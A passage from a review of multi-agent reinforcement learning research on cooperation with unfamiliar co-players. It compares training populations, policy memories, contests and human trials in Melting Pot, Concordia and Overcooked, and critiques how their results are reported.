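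Shared rewards also make learning harder. When an agent receives the group's average reward, it is hard to isolate the effect of its own actions, and the agent can learn to do little while others do the work. Some of the prosocial agents' low scores may therefore reflect poor skill rather than too much trust.

The pattern has exceptions. In Cleanup, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random. In version 2.0, prosocial agents again did worse overall, but they had the best scores in Cleanup, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two apple-harvesting games and Stag Hunt. The reversal in Stag Hunt is hard to interpret because Agapiou and colleagues changed the scenarios and the algorithms, and did three training runs per game instead of one. A background population with more stag hunters could cause such a reversal by itself.

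The ranking also depends on whose rewards count. The main Melting Pot score counts only the focal players' returns, so a focal player that lets others exploit it scores poorly. Leibo and colleagues also measured the background players' returns in scenarios where the focal players were visitors, meaning they were not the majority. These returns were higher on average when the visitors were prosocial. In Chicken, prosocial visitors greatly increased the background players' average return but made their returns slightly less equal, probably because not every background player found a visitor to exploit.

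### Populations with varied preferences

If a population of pure cooperators is fragile, one remedy is to mix agents with different attitudes to sharing. In their 2020 study of social preferences, McKee and colleagues gave each agent a preferred split of rewards, expressed as an angle. The actual split is

θ = arctan(average reward of the other players / own reward)

and the agent maximises

r − w · |θ* − θ|

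where r is its own reward, θ* is its preferred angle and w sets how much the preference matters. An agent with θ* = 0° is selfish, one with 45° wants equal shares, and one with 90° wants the others to get everything.

Populations of 30 agents were trained in HarvestPatch and Cleanup, with five agents playing in each episode. Twelve populations per game were uniform, with every agent in a population having the same preference (0°, 45° or 90°). Another 80 were varied, with preferences spread around an average between 15° and 75°. The varied populations had a higher median return in both games. In Cleanup, it was 14.4, compared with 4.2 for the uniform populations (p = 0.020).

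The results for total return are different. The table lists the average total for several types of population, followed by an equality score from 0 (one agent gets everything) to 1 (all agents get the same).

| Preferences | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All at 45° | 666 / 0.97 | 1 / 0.54 |
| Varied around 45° | 764 / 0.95 | 6 / 0.38 |
| Varied around 75° | 1,168 / 0.76 | 1,939 / 0.87 |
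| All at 90° | 1,553 / 0.29 | 564 / 0.41 |

Populations of uniform altruists earned the highest total reward in HarvestPatch. Each agent wanted the others to have the apples, but some agents had to eat them, so the populations specialised and a few agents collected most of the reward. McKee and colleagues use the median reward because it reflects both the total and how equally the agents share it.

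It is less clear that variety caused the improvement. The most successful varied populations had an average preference of 75°, and no uniform populations had that average for comparison. At 45°, the only average both types shared, varied populations earned 15% more in total in HarvestPatch, a difference of only about one and a half standard errors, and neither type earned much in Cleanup. Strong but not total concern for others may have mattered more than the differences between agents.

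McKee and colleagues treat a high median as a sign that agents have learned general policies. This is plausible because each agent met many different groups, but they did not test the agents with unseen co-players.

### Replaying earlier policies, and a gain of 402%

Qiu and colleagues tried to get varied policies from a single training run. Their method, ranked policy memory (RPM), saves the agents' policies after each update and groups them into ranks by the reward they earned in training. At the start of each episode, stored policies have a 50% chance of replacing the current ones. The program picks a rank at random for each player and then a policy from that rank, so weak, middling and strong policies all appear often.

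*RPM* trained agents in six Melting Pot games and tested them in one scenario per game. Its method, which keeps a memory of earlier policies, improved performance by about 402% on average compared with MAPPO, a standard algorithm. All agents share one policy network, so MAPPO without the memory is a form of self-play. The comparison is therefore between self-play with the current policy alone and self-play with hundreds of its earlier versions.

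The 402% gain is relative to MAPPO's score, which was poor in several of the scenarios, and a small gain can be a huge percentage of a score near zero. If the figure is the average of six percentages, for example, it could come from five gains of 50% and one of 2,162%. RPM scored 0.76 in Pure Coordination, so a MAPPO score of about 0.034 there would produce the large gain. The figure does not show how close the agents came to the best possible score. In the conference version of the paper, Qiu and colleagues (2023) reported an average gain of 818%, about twice as large.

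In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Cleanup scenarios, the best policy is to take advantage of the other players. RPM's improvement there would therefore mean that agents had become better at exploiting cooperators, not better at cooperating.

A more informative comparison kept the memory but removed the ranks, so the program drew from all stored policies with equal probability. The score fell sharply in Pure Coordination, from 0.76 to 0.22, and from 10.56 to 9.78 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Stored policies are often weak ones from early in training. In Stag Hunt, more than 600 of them had low scores. Drawing with equal probability therefore gives agents a large pool of policies that includes many weak ones.

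The effect is less certain in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When Qiu and colleagues kept the ranks but made them wider, the score fell as low as 4.24. Very wide ranks should behave much like having no ranks, which scored 9.78, so part of the variation may be chance. They ran RPM with only three seeds and took several attempts to choose the width of the ranks for each game.

Old policies are also limited to behaviour that the agents have already tried. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional Distillation*, give the example of agents that have learned to back down in Chicken and then meet aggressive strangers. Their method trains a second set of policies to act as co-players, alternately making them imitate the learners and pushing them towards actions that the learners do not prefer. They report better results than earlier methods in cooperative, competitive and mixed-motive games. The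 method directly addresses the problem in the Stag Hunt example because it changes how the co-players behave instead of adding more that behave the same way. However, co-players that differ from the learners may still not resemble the strangers the agents will meet.

### A contest won by hand-written rules

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition in which researchers outside these groups could use any method. It attracted more than 600 participants. Teams prepared agents for four games with 7 to 16 players: the Prisoner's Dilemma, Cleanup, a game about claiming territory and a game about planting berries. They could practise on 22 public scenarios and inspect the code of the background players. The final ranking used 51 hidden scenarios, with 80 episodes for each submission.

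Of the 23 teams in the final, eight beat the best of the standard algorithms. The top-ranked entry used a separate set of hand-written rules for each game rather than a learned population. The rules included ways to tell teammates from strangers, avoid attacks and find the shortest path to a goal. Its developers improved the rules by watching how well they worked. The other successful entries included reinforcement learning with adjusted rewards, training for a shared team reward, and a combination of imitation and reinforcement learning.

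Trivedi and colleagues suggest that hand-written rules did well because people can easily understand these games, and that learned agents might have the advantage in more complicated ones. They also think the hidden scenarios were more similar to the public ones than they had intended. Teams could therefore prepare for the kinds of co-player their agents would meet, which makes the contest a weaker test of generalisation than it seems.

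Teams with high scores often left the background players with low returns, and these returns were especially low when the teams used hand-written rules. In one territory game, two focal agents eliminated the only background player and then divided the land between them. This strategy scored well because the ranking counted only focal players' rewards. The top two teams also ranked highly because of excellent results in a few games, and did very badly in others. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that future contests should use several measures of social welfare and rank teams separately on each game.

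The contest shows that knowledge of a game and its likely players can beat training with varied co-players, at least when the score ignores how everyone else does. The teams' methods differed in too many ways to tell whether larger training populations would have helped the learned agents.

### Adapting to a co-player, and being exploited for it

An agent that can recognise its co-player during an episode should not have to choose between trusting everyone and trusting no one. Weis and colleagues' agents learned to recognise co-players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma by training against both fixed strategies and other learners, and the learners came to cooperate with each other. The researchers attribute this cooperation to extortion, in which a player makes cooperation the other's best reply but keeps the larger share of the reward.

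They reproduced the process one stage at a time, with ten random seeds:

1. They trained an agent only against fixed random strategies, and it learned to adapt to each one.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because an agent that always looks for the best response will cooperate on unfair terms if defecting earns even less.
3. They trained two extorters against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, first within episodes and then through changes to its network, and both became more cooperative.

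The frozen agent in the second stage had trained against strategies from a continuous range, in effect an unlimited number of partners, and it adapted well to them. An unseen co-player trained specifically to exploit this adaptation could still do so. Training with more fixed partners might even make such an agent easier to exploit, if it made the agent quicker to find the best response.

The agents that cooperated in the third stage were training together, so we can't infer whether agents from separate runs would cooperate. In the mixed training, cooperation disappeared when Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies. But for one of their two algorithms, they also removed an initial phase of learning from games between such strategies, so that algorithm's result can't be attributed to removing the fixed strategies alone.

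### Language-model agents among strangers

Agents built on large language models start with a lot of knowledge about people, so they may need no training population to play well with unseen co-players. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) reports on a 2024 contest that tested this in Concordia, which simulates social situations in text. Players describe what they want to do, and a program called the Game Master determines what happens and calculates the scores.

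The contest had five settings: friends choosing a pub, haggling, forming a state, collective action by workers and a reality show. Contestants wrote the code around a model rather than training the model itself. This code might store memories, do calculations or organise what the model reads. After practising on public scenarios, their agents faced hidden ones with unfamiliar co-players, in both resident and visitor mode. The five best agents then played with one another to decide the winner.

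Smith and colleagues tried to avoid rewarding exploitation by choosing scenarios in which an agent does well only if it finds opportunities for mutual gain. The background players included naive altruists, stubborn players and players who cooperate only if others do. The choice of scenarios makes a high score easier to interpret than in Melting Pot, but it leaves out situations where a designer might most want to know how an agent behaves, such as when the agent could profit from a stranger's trust.

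Some agents did moderately well in negotiation but struggled in complex situations where they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. Both skills involve changing what other players do, whereas most training with varied partners teaches an agent to respond to them. The contest took place in 2024, so current models may not have these weaknesses.

### Was it the number of co-players or the mix?

None of these experiments compared small and large populations while keeping the mix of co-players the same.

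| Study | What differed between conditions | Population size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leibo and colleagues | Own or shared reward | Equal to the number of players |
| McKee and colleagues, 2020 | Spread and average of preferences | Always 30 |
| Qiu and colleagues, RPM against MAPPO | Whether earlier policies take part | One current policy, or hundreds of earlier ones as well |
| Qiu and colleagues, with and without ranks | How often each stored policy appears | Hundreds in both |
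| Weis and colleagues | Whether fixed strategies take part, and whether agents know their opponent | Not varied separately |
| Smith and colleagues | Code around the language model | No training population |

RPM comes closest to testing population size, but its larger pool also contains weaker policies, and the result in Pure Coordination suggests that the proportions of weaker and stronger policies matter a lot. The direct evidence on size in mixed-motive games comes from HarvestPatch and the two-player "in the Matrix" games. In HarvestPatch, populations of up to eight made no visible difference. In the "in the Matrix" games, training with populations of three and five beat self-play on every map.

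Both of those experiments measured only the reward of the agents being tested. The gains in the Prisoner's Dilemma could therefore have come from cooperating more or from exploiting co-players better. To find out which, an experimenter could train populations of different sizes with the same share of cooperators, test them with several different mixes of unseen co-players, and report the co-players' returns alongside the agents' own.

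## Trials with human partners

Most of this research aims to produce agents that cooperate with people, who may not resemble any simulated population. People play slowly, make mistakes and adapt to their partners. In the main trials, which use Overcooked, agents trained with varied partners have usually outscored self-play agents. Adding weaker partners to the training pool and using records of human play have both helped, but none of these trials isolates the effect of population size.

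### Self-play agents meet people

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They used half of these games to build a human model by behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict what a person would do in each situation. They then trained an agent with this model as its partner. For comparison, they trained other agents by self-play and in a population of three. In the population, they regularly replaced the worst agents with copies of the best that had slightly different training settings.

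Sixty people recruited online each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01). It scored highest in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other agents in the remaining two.

In Asymmetric Advantages, which has two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one and waited beside it while the person filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-trained agents usually kept going in one direction and repeatedly collided with the person until the person gave way.

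The human-model agent's lead was smaller with people than with a second human model built from the other half of the recorded games. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned how to get good results with an inflexible agent, which the model could not do. In Cramped Room, for example, people learned to stay off the only route a self-play agent would take when carrying a finished soup.

### Fictitious co-play and its weaker partners

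Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced fictitious co-play to train agents that play well with people without recording any human games. They trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random seed, and saved each one before training, when it earned about half its final reward, and after training. A new agent then trained with these 96 frozen policies, drawing one at random as its partner in each episode. The seeds were meant to supply different conventions, and the checkpoints, which required no extra training, were meant to supply different levels of skill.

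They compared this agent with three others that used the same learning algorithm and network. One trained by self-play, one by population play with 32 agents, and one with a model of human play. They also tested a version of fictitious co-play that used only the 32 fully trained partners.

In the trial, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games, four in each of five kitchens, with a different agent in each of the four. After every two games, they said which of the two partners they preferred and how strongly. They earned a bonus of 10 cents per dish, which averaged $6.74 per person, or about 3.4 dishes per game.

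The table compares fictitious co-play with each alternative. The t statistic is the difference between two agents divided by its standard error, so a larger value is stronger evidence that fictitious co-play did better.

| Alternative | Dishes delivered (t) | Stated preference (t) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play | 12.3 | 4.9 |
| Population play with 32 agents | 8.2 | 2.5 |
| Training with a human model | 7.8 | 2.0 |
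| Fictitious co-play without weaker checkpoints | 14.4 | 3.0 |

All of these differences are significant, although the preference over the human-model agent is only barely so (p = 0.047). Each agent played about 456 games, so the values for dishes are roughly comparable. The version without weaker checkpoints trailed the full method by about as much as self-play did, so training with 32 expert partners seems to have helped very little with human partners.

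Removing the checkpoints also cut the pool from 96 policies to 32, but results in the appendix to *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* largely rule out the smaller size as the cause of the drop. These results are for pools of different sizes, tested with a human model in games of 540 steps.

| Training pool | Policies in the pool | Dishes per game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 runs with checkpoints | 12 | 8.4 |
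| 8 runs with checkpoints | 24 | 9.1 |
| 16 runs with checkpoints | 48 | 10.2 |
| 32 runs with checkpoints | 96 | 10.6 |
| 64 runs with checkpoints | 192 | 10.4 |
| 128 runs with checkpoints | 384 | 10.8 |
| 32 runs, fully trained agents only | 32 | 4.7 |
| 32 runs, fully trained agents with varied networks | 32 | 7.0 |

An agent trained with twelve policies of mixed skill did much better than one trained with 32 experts. When the pool included weaker checkpoints, increasing the number of runs in it from 4 to 32 added 2.2 dishes, or 26%, but going from 32 to 128 added only 0.2, which is within the variation between training seeds. Varying the size of the partners' networks and whether they had a memory also helped, but only when the pool had no weaker checkpoints.

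Training with weaker partners may matter so much because people stand still for much of the game. Self-play agents rarely meet an idle partner in training, while agents trained with weaker partners often do. One participant said that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way". Weaker partners also leave the kitchen in unusual states, which Gessler and colleagues found to be the main source of difficulty in Overcooked. The fictitious co-play agent moved more than the other agents in all but one kitchen and, like the human players, used both pots almost equally.

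### Generating an unlimited number of partners

A designer can also create new partners without running more self-play. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, developed a method called GAMMA that learns from recorded games how players differ. One network, the encoder, compresses a game τ into 16 numbers, z, which summarise a player's style. Another network, the decoder, predicts the player's next action from z and the game so far. Training maximises

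E[ Σ log p(aₜ | z, game so far) ] − β·KL( q(z | τ) ‖ N(0, I) )

where q is the encoder's distribution for z and N(0, I) is a standard normal distribution. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second keeps the styles close to a standard normal distribution, so that a z drawn at random from it should also give a plausible player.

The method draws a new z for each training episode, and the decoder plays as the partner. The population therefore has no fixed size, but the variety of partners still depends on the recorded games.

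Liang and colleagues tested nine agents with 80 people in one-minute games. They used Counter Circuit and a harder version, Multi-strategy Counter, where players can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. The first number in each cell is the agent's average score after training directly with a pool or human model, and the second is its average score after training with partners generated from the same source.

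| Source of partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fictitious co-play pool | 26.2 / 57.9 | 34.4 / 65.4 |
| CoMeDi pool | 56.9 / 72.2 | 27.1 / 34.7 |
| Maximum-entropy pool | 76.2 / 81.1 | 64.0 / 88.3 |
| Human games | 53.5 / 59.7 | 85.3 / 77.5 |
| Maximum-entropy pool and human games | – / 91.1 | – / 93.1 |

Generated partners raised the score in seven of the eight direct comparisons, and more than doubled it for the fictitious co-play pool in Counter Circuit. Neither the small gain for the maximum-entropy pool in Counter Circuit (p = 0.64) nor the drop with human games in Multi-strategy Counter (p = 0.07) was significant. Drawing more partners from the same training runs can help, but it can't add a strategy that the original pool lacks. No agent in the CoMeDi pool used tomatoes, so the generated partners didn't either, and both agents trained from that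 pool did badly in Multi-strategy Counter.

For the last row, Liang and colleagues adjusted the model using human games and sampled styles near the average human z. They report improvements of 60% and 43% over the strongest earlier methods in the two kitchens, but their published scores show improvements of 20% and 9%. The lead over the human-model agent in Multi-strategy Counter was not significant (p = 0.43).

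In this trial's Multi-strategy Counter kitchen, the agent trained with an ordinary human model scored 85.3, while the best agent trained directly with a simulated pool scored 64.0. Fictitious co-play scored lower than the human-model agent in both kitchens, whereas Strouse and colleagues found the opposite.

The two trials gave these methods different resources. Liang and colleagues' fictitious co-play pool came from 8 runs, compared with Strouse and colleagues' 32, and their agent trained with it for a tenth as long. They also had more human data, with 15 recorded games for Counter Circuit and 38 shorter ones for Multi-strategy Counter, while Strouse and colleagues had five per kitchen. The smaller pool probably explains only part of the reversal, because Strouse and colleagues' agent delivered only 14% fewer dishes with the human model when its pool came from 8 runs instead of 32.

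### Agents that infer a partner's strategy

Recent trials have tested agents that work out how a person is playing and adjust during the game. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes an agent called TALENTS, which starts from a generative model like GAMMA's and sorts the styles into K types. The agent learns a response to each type. During a game, every type predicts the partner's next action, and the agent updates its weight w for each type in two steps:

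1. Multiply w by p^η, where p is the probability that the type gave to the partner's actual action and η sets the speed of learning. Then rescale the weights to sum to 1.
2. Replace w with (1 − α)·w + α/K, where α is a small number.

The agent then plays its response to the type with the highest weight.

Suppose there are two types, onion-fetchers and soup-servers, with η = 1 and α = 0.1. However long a partner fetches onions, the weight on soup-servers never falls below 0.05. If the partner then starts taking actions that are four times as likely for a soup-server, that type has the larger weight after two actions. Without the second step, its weight could have fallen so close to zero that this would take much longer. In simulated games where the partner changed halfway through, an agent without this step earned less in the second half.

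The human trial recruited 119 people. Each played three four-minute rounds in one of three kitchens, with TALENTS, a GAMMA agent and an ordinary best-response agent trained with a pool. TALENTS scored significantly higher than both (p < 0.05 for each). People also rated it higher than the ordinary agent for teamwork and trust. The researchers removed inactive players and careless survey answers, which, judging from the statistics, left about 86 people in the analysis of scores and 64 in the analysis of ratings.

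Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, tested an agent that switches between five or six learned skills, with a training bonus that keeps the skills distinct. They compared it with HiPT, an earlier skill-switching agent, after training both with the same pool of 16 partners. The 24 people who completed a session with each agent scored higher on average with the new one in all five kitchens. The gains calculated from the published averages range from 30% in Coordination Ring to 75% in Forced Coordination, although the text gives a range of 22% to 47%.

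Population size cannot explain this difference, since both agents had the same training partners. However, Ahmad and colleagues report no significance test. In their tests with a human model, a single-policy agent trained on the same pool outscored HiPT in every kitchen, but they did not test that agent with people. The trial therefore doesn't show that switching skills is better than having one good policy.

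Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, studied teams of two people and one agent. Covering every possible combination of partners is harder in larger teams. With eight kinds of partner, an agent can face eight situations in a two-player game but 36 when it has two partners. Their agent recognises which team in its training pool played most like the current one. In training, it earns a bonus when play becomes more like that of high-scoring teams. They report that, in a trial with 30 people, teams performed better with this agent than with agents trained by the maximum-entropy method or GAMMA.

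What an agent learns about simulated partners can carry over to people, at least roughly. Zhang and colleagues used their agent's internal state to estimate the skill of its human partners, and the players classed as most skilled also reported the most experience with Overcooked. The agent predicted people's movements better than chance. Teams scored higher when its predictions were more accurate, but this may be because skilled players are easier to predict.

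### What a team score can hide

People's ability to adapt makes these scores harder to interpret. Liang and colleagues found that scores rose as people played more games, and about half of their participants described themselves as new to Overcooked. Like Strouse and colleagues, they randomised the order of the agents, which stops this learning from favouring one agent. But someone who changes partner after a minute has little time to learn an agent's habits. Short games therefore favour agents that are easy to work with immediately, and might underrate an agent that a person could learn to play well with over several days.

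A good team score also may not show how much each partner contributed. In a study from *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved from game to game, but teams of one person and one agent scored about the same throughout. The agent could do most of the cooking alone, which masked any improvement by the person. The number of dishes each partner delivered changed even though the team's total did not.

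The opposite can happen with a weak agent, when a person compensates by doing more. Two agents trained with populations of different sizes could then get similar scores even if one was much more tiresome to play with. Asking people which agent they prefer can reveal this. In Strouse and colleagues' trial, the human-model agent and the population-play agent did not differ significantly in dishes delivered, but people preferred the human-model agent (p = 0.003). In Multi-strategy Counter, Liang and colleagues' participants rated the agent trained with partners generated from human games higher than the one trained with an ordinary human model, even though the first agent had a lower average score.

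In the TALENTS trial, people took three or four actions in the time an agent could take ten, so the researchers slowed the agents down. Without such a limit, an agent might score well by being fast instead of by cooperating. However, the researchers warn that slowing the agents may have interfered with their longer-term planning.

### Has anyone varied population size with people?

None of these trials compared several population sizes while keeping everything else the same. Strouse and colleagues came closest with self-play and population play, which used the same algorithm, network and number of training steps per agent, but populations of 1 and 32. Fictitious co-play led self-play by 12.3 standard errors and population play by 8.2, so population play led self-play by about 4.1, a significant difference. (The same subtraction gives human-model training a lead of 4.5 over self-play, which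 matches the published figure.)

This is evidence that a larger population can improve performance with human partners, but it covers only two population sizes. The population also received 32 times as much training in total, and all the population-play agents came from a single training run, so another population of 32 might do better or worse. Carroll and colleagues' population of three seems to have had no advantage over self-play. Strouse and colleagues suspect that it was too small to stay diverse, though replacing the worst agents with copies of the best could also have made its members similar.

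For frozen pools, the evidence on size comes from simulated partners. Strouse and colleagues compared 4 to 128 runs using a model of a human player, and Teiletche and colleagues varied the number of scripted cooks but did not run a human trial. The gain from a larger pool may be smaller with people, because they can work around an agent's weaknesses in ways that a fixed model cannot. All of these trials used Overcooked, so they don't test whether population size matters less with human partners in games where players affect each other only weakly.
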